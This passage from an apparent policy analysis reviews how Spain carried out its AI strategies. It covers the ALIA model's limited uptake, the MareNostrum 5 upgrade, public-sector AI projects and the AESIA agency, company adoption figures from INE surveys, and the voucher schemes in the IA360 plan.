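There is little evidence so far that ALIA is widely used. Version 2606 had 1,059 downloads in a month, according to its download page. That figure excludes older versions, access through companies such as Opper and any use in public offices, but it is low for a model meant to support a national industry. *España tiene un plan casi perfecto para convertirse en una potencia* (Pastor, 2026) describes ALIA as still a source of doubt almost two years after its launch. The gap ALIA was meant to fill has also narrowed. By November 2026, more than 19,000 open models could handle Spanish, according to *La IA en español despega con más de 19.000 modelos abiertos* (Euronews, 2026).

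### MareNostrum 5, data centres and the gigafactory

The MareNostrum 5 supercomputer opened at the end of 2023 and cost €151 million. The government promised to add an AI section, costing €55–90 million, that would raise its capacity from 312 to more than 450 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) by the end of 2025. These figures measure high-precision arithmetic, as the main supercomputer ranking does, but AI training can use faster, less precise calculations. The increase of about 45% could therefore mean a much larger gain for language models.

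The upgrade appears to be late. In September 2026, nine months after the deadline, Pastor described the expansion as contracted, a stage before delivery. The Xataka article he links to gives a budget of €129 million, over 40% more than the top of the planned range. BSC's June 2026 documentation still lists the original 1,120 accelerated nodes as the hardware for all its models. The government achieved a related aim when the EU chose Barcelona as one of its first seven "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also serve start-ups.

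The government also promised to make 20% of supercomputing capacity available to industry by the end of 2025. EU rules allow companies to use up to that share of Europe's large supercomputers, so the government could meet this milestone by opening access, even if few firms applied. Judging whether the policy worked would require figures for the hours companies used, and none are known.

The government planned to regulate data centres by writing the EU's energy efficiency directive into Spanish law before the end of 2024. Centres above 500 kilowatts would have to publish data on their energy and water use, and those above 1,000 kilowatts would also be expected to plan for reusing waste heat. A planning framework, due at the same time, would steer new centres to suitable areas and speed up permits for those with a sustainability seal. A quality mark for energy-efficient AI was due by the end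 of 2025. It is unclear how much of this Spain completed on time.

In September 2026 the government presented IA360, its newest computing plan, which includes an AI gigafactory with up to 100,000 specialised chips, about 22 times the number of GPUs in MareNostrum 5's accelerated section. The 2024 Strategy did not include a gigafactory, but the January 2026 revision of the recovery plan added money for gigafactories. Pastor listed the gigafactory among IA360's goals, next to promises of Spanish models and AI for companies that he traced back to 2020.

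## AI in public administration and companies

The government wanted public offices to be among the first users of ALIA, both to improve their services and to set an example for companies. It wanted small firms to follow, with the help of vouchers, advice and venture capital. Levers 5 to 8 of the 2024 Strategy cover these plans, together with cybersecurity and the work of AESIA, the supervisory agency.

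### One route for government projects

Public administration received little funding under the ENIA. By April 2024, €13.4 million had been allotted to 24 public-sector initiatives. This was about 2% of the €600 million total, an average of about €560,000 per initiative. Spain was nevertheless fairly advanced in digital services. In 2022, 84% of its internet users dealt with public bodies online, compared with 74% in the EU.

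In the 2024 Strategy, Gobierno de España set out a single procedure for new AI projects in the central administration:

1. A ministry or agency proposes a use to the digital ministry, through its General Secretariat for Digital Administration.
2. The digital ministry selects and ranks the proposals, and reports its choices to a committee on which every ministry sits.
3. Small companies and start-ups build the systems, mainly by training ALIA further for a specific task. A new public body with its own specialists would later take over this work.
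4. AESIA reviews the result and can give it a quality seal. The models also enter the regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment, where they help officials write guides to the EU's AI regulation.

Finished systems would go into a shared catalogue for other agencies to reuse. This should keep ministries from paying separately for similar chatbots, but it also makes them all wait for one office with a budget of €21 million. That budget would fund fewer than 40 projects at the average cost of the ENIA initiatives.

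The procedure also relied on ALIA being ready on time. The laboratory that would run the pilots was due by the end of 2024, a year before the instruction-tuned version of ALIA-40b came out. Any system built in the meantime had to use a smaller model or one from another developer.

AESIA's share of the work is unclear. The strategy's diagram of the procedure limits the formal conformity check to high-risk systems, but elsewhere the government made the agency responsible for validating every system based on ALIA and every specialised model that public bodies use.

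### What became of the public-sector promises

The government had already promised the innovation laboratory in 2020, under the name GobTechLab, and the 2024 Strategy lists a GovTechLab among the projects already under way. Shared AI services and common rules for the administration's data were due by the end of 2025. It is unclear whether the laboratory, the services or the rules existed by their deadlines, or whether any project has gone through all four steps.

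The most concrete of the shared services was a voice assistant for 060, the government's information helpline. It was to draw on a shared knowledge base covering all the administration's work, produce documents on request, put official information into plain language, and recognise callers' age and mood. The EU regulation's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, but a helpline that inferred mood from callers' voices would probably count as high-risk. The assistant had no deadline of its own, and it is unclear whether it ever took calls.

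When the government launched ALIA in January 2025, it presented the first two pilots: an internal chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors diagnose heart failure earlier. It is unclear whether either became a regular service.

In September 2025 the digital minister, Óscar López, presented the principles of another strategy, for 2026–2030, with measures on AI in the civil service (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López defiende ante la OCDE el potencial transformador de la IA* (2025)). Regions also have their own projects. The Madrid region plans to add 30 AI agents to its online services and use AI to help residents avoid unnecessary paperwork, according to Libertad Digital's *La Comunidad de Madrid incorporará 30 agentes de IA* (2026).

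The 2020 strategy promised a GobTechLab register of automated systems. On 26 May 2026 ministers approved an AI bill that would create an inventory of the AI systems used in the state's administrative procedures, Gobierno de España announced. The 2020 promise was probably still unmet five and a half years later, since a government with a working register would have little need for a law to create one. The bill may also have lapsed, because Spain held a general election on 29 November 2026 and unfinished bills lapse when parliament dissolves.

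### AESIA and the cybersecurity law

The three initiatives under lever 8 cover very different work but share one milestone, "AESIA operativa" (AESIA operational), due at the end of 2024. AESIA was to run a think tank with an annual programme of debates and published reports, supervise high-risk AI systems, and represent Spain on the EU's AI board. One model for the think tank was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed a month before ministers approved the strategy.

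An agency with a director and some staff could arguably meet that milestone. It could not have enforced much by then, because the first bans in the EU regulation applied only from February 2025. Spain's government was still trying to get its own penalty rules through parliament in May 2026, 17 months after AESIA was supposed to be operational. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a set of slides on that month's bill, lists sanctions for companies that put prohibited systems on the market.

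The sandbox has run, and the government called the experience satisfactory in May 2026. It wanted the bill to settle how such test environments should work. The 2024 Strategy had promised the first places in the sandbox to public-sector models, but it is unclear whether they got them. It is also unclear whether AESIA has reviewed any model used by a public body, or ALIA, which the minister's prologue had placed under the agency's "supervision and certification".

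The title of the cybersecurity law initiative mentions only a draft, but the table of milestones lists "approval of the law" by the end of 2024. The government missed that date, as ministers did not approve a preliminary draft until January 2025. It is unclear whether parliament has since passed the law. The other cybersecurity initiative mostly lists money that INCIBE had already committed: about €12 million for work combining AI and cybersecurity, and €48 million for buying innovative products.

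### How many companies use AI

España Digital 2025 aimed for at least 25% of companies to be using AI and big data by 2025, whereas Component 16 set the 25% target for AI alone. The difference matters because far more companies analyse data than use AI. In early 2025, 41.4% of companies with ten or more employees analysed data with their own staff, while 21.1% used AI, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2025).

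The table shows the percentage of companies using AI. It leaves out 2023, and a dash marks other missing figures.

| Year | 10 or more employees | 250 or more | Fewer than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.3 | 33.1 | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 11.8 | 41.2 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 12.4 | 44 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 21.1 | – | 13.4 |
| 2026 | 33.6 | – | – |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the 2024 Strategy, which also puts AI use in 2022 at 9.4% among companies with 10 to 49 employees and 20% among those with 50 to 249. The overall figure for 2024 comes from INE's *Nuevos usos TIC en las empresas 2024* (2024), and the figure for large companies that year comes from Newsbook. The latest figure is from INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026). El Plural's *Una de cada tres empresas españolas ya utiliza inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported a wide gap between large and small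 businesses.

INE surveys about 15,000 companies with ten or more employees and 10,000 smaller ones, and asks what technology they used in the first quarter of the year. The survey excludes farms, banks, schools and hospitals. The questions follow a common European method, which covers text mining, speech and image recognition, language generation, machine learning, automated office processes and autonomous machines (ESMARTCITY, 2025). A company counts as using AI if it uses any one of these, so one whose staff write advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that trains its own models.

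Spain therefore missed the 25% target in the 2025 survey but probably met it during 2025. If use grew evenly between the two surveys, the share passed 25% around June. This applies only to companies with at least ten employees, although the target did not mention a size limit. Among smaller companies with an internet connection, 13.4% used AI in 2025, which is about 11% of all smaller companies. Most Spanish companies are this small, so the share of all companies using AI was far below 25% in early 2025.

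The jump to 33.6% also may not be directly comparable with earlier changes, because INE adopted a new classification of economic activities in 2026. The share of companies paying for cloud services seems to have fallen from 44.3% to 39.4% in the same year, and the use of social media fell too. Companies are unlikely to have abandoned the cloud on that scale, so some of the drop may come from the new classification. If it gave more weight to less digital businesses, it would have lowered the AI figure as well, and the real increase in AI use could be larger than the 12.5 points in the table.

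### Did the strategies make the difference?

The share of Spanish companies using AI rose only from 11.8% to 12.4% between 2022 and 2024, while the government was awarding most of the ENIA's grants. The EU average rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024. Spain was ahead of that average in 2022 but behind it by 2024. However, the ENIA's company grants went to only 217 projects, too few to shift the national average even if the projects were good.

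The 2024 Strategy has a better claim to have raised AI adoption, since its vouchers for small firms were due to start in mid-2024, just before adoption in Spain rose sharply. But most of the increase would probably have happened without the strategy, because adoption also rose sharply elsewhere in the EU. Eurostat put the EU average at 20% in 2025, up 6.5 points from a year earlier, while INE's figure for Spain rose by 8.7 points. The difference of roughly two points covers everything particular to Spain, including the vouchers, catching up after falling behind, and sampling error.

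Differences within Spain also suggest that a company's sector and size affect its use of AI much more than the programmes it can apply for. In 2025, 30.1% of companies in the Madrid region used AI, compared with 11.1% in Cantabria, although the national schemes were open to both. The share was 25.7% in services and 11.4% in construction.

Rodríguez-Fernández (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España*, describes AI adoption in Spain as accelerating markedly. Such acceleration is common with new technologies, which often spread slowly at first and then quickly as companies copy each other. Salas Fumás (2026), in *La adopción de las tecnologías IA por las empresas*, uses theories of this kind to explain adoption across the EU, and treats adoption as only the first step towards higher productivity.

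Survey data already exist for comparing companies that received aid with similar companies that did not. The Spanish innovation foundation Cotec (2025) used INE's company-level records up to early 2024 to study what predicts AI adoption and how adoption affects productivity. For the comparison, researchers would have to link such records to the lists of companies that received vouchers and extend them to 2025 and 2026, when most of the growth took place.

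### Vouchers, advice and venture capital

The government wanted to extend the Kit Digital vouchers from the second half of 2024 to cover AI products for managing customers, analysing data and automating internal processes. Kit Consulting would first pay for an adviser to help a company decide what it needed. The government expected Kit Consulting to reach 15,000 companies with up to €300 million, or about €20,000 each.

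The milestone for Kit Digital and Kit Consulting was "programmes to promote and adopt AI in small firms" by the end of 2024. The government could meet it by opening the schemes to applications. It is unclear how many companies received an AI product through Kit Digital or advice on AI through Kit Consulting. A count of AI products would have to exclude other purchases, since the Kit Digital totals would include a firm that used its voucher for an ordinary customer database.

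The Next Tech fund could reach €4,000 million and invest directly or through other funds. The government proposed to use €400 million of that for AI and to extend the fund to companies at the earliest stage. The milestone for mid-2026, "Next Tech investments focused on AI", specifies no amount, so two or three small deals would satisfy it. It is unclear how much the fund has invested in AI. Spain reported a lack of demand for the fund, so the full €400 million looks unlikely.

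The third initiative for companies was more closely tied to ALIA. Companies would get a secure place to adapt language models and test products before selling them, with support teams in several regions. Groups of companies, universities and public bodies would work on models for health, education, law and finance, communication and public administration. A separate programme would support start-ups. The government promised only to design the support programme by the end of 2025. The agreement on language-technology businesses that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center signed in May 2026 may be part of this plan, in which case the practical work began months after the design was due.

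### IA360 returns to the same problems

On 21 September 2026 Pedro Sánchez announced IA360, which La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026) describes as a roadmap of concrete actions for the next 12 months. Its overall aim is to move Spain into the top five of Stanford University's index of AI activity, where it ranked seventh in 2024. The index covers much more than the use of AI, so Spain could climb through research or investment even if the average small firm used AI no more than before.

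The largest measure for companies is a €600 million voucher scheme, which is also open to the self-employed (Europa Press, *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones*, 2026). The government hopes to reach 25,000 companies, with about €24,000 for each. The money has to pay for services that change how a business works, by developing software, connecting systems or preparing data, and can't be spent on a plain subscription (Marquez, *El gran plan español para la IA no va solo de superordenadores*, 2026). A pilot is due in the first half of 2027, before the general call.

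The ban on subscriptions is a sensible correction. A chatbot subscription is enough for a company to count as an AI user in INE's survey, and a third of the larger companies already do, so paying for more subscriptions would achieve little. The ban does not remove the risk that suppliers will sell every customer the same thing. MuyPymes' *Bono IA para pymes* (2026) warned of a new race to sell generic packages. To prevent this, officials would need to check what changed in each company, which is much slower than checking an invoice.

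Much of this resembles earlier measures. The voucher combines the aims of Kit Digital and Kit Consulting and has nearly the €650 million the government set aside for the two in 2024. IA360 also includes Red NEURONA, a network of centres where small firms can test AI on their own data, which resembles the secure environment promised two years earlier. The government also plans an AI assistant in Mi Carpeta Ciudadana, the online folder where people see their dealings with the administration. It is due in 2027, three years after the government described the assistant for the 060 helpline.

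The source of the €600 million is unclear. Spain's deadline for completing its recovery plan had passed three weeks before the announcement, so the government probably can't use the recovery fund as it did for the earlier schemes. A different government may also have to launch the voucher's pilot and the citizens' assistant, which were both still to come after the November election. The day after the vote, Libertad Digital explained the time limits for forming a new government or repeating the election.
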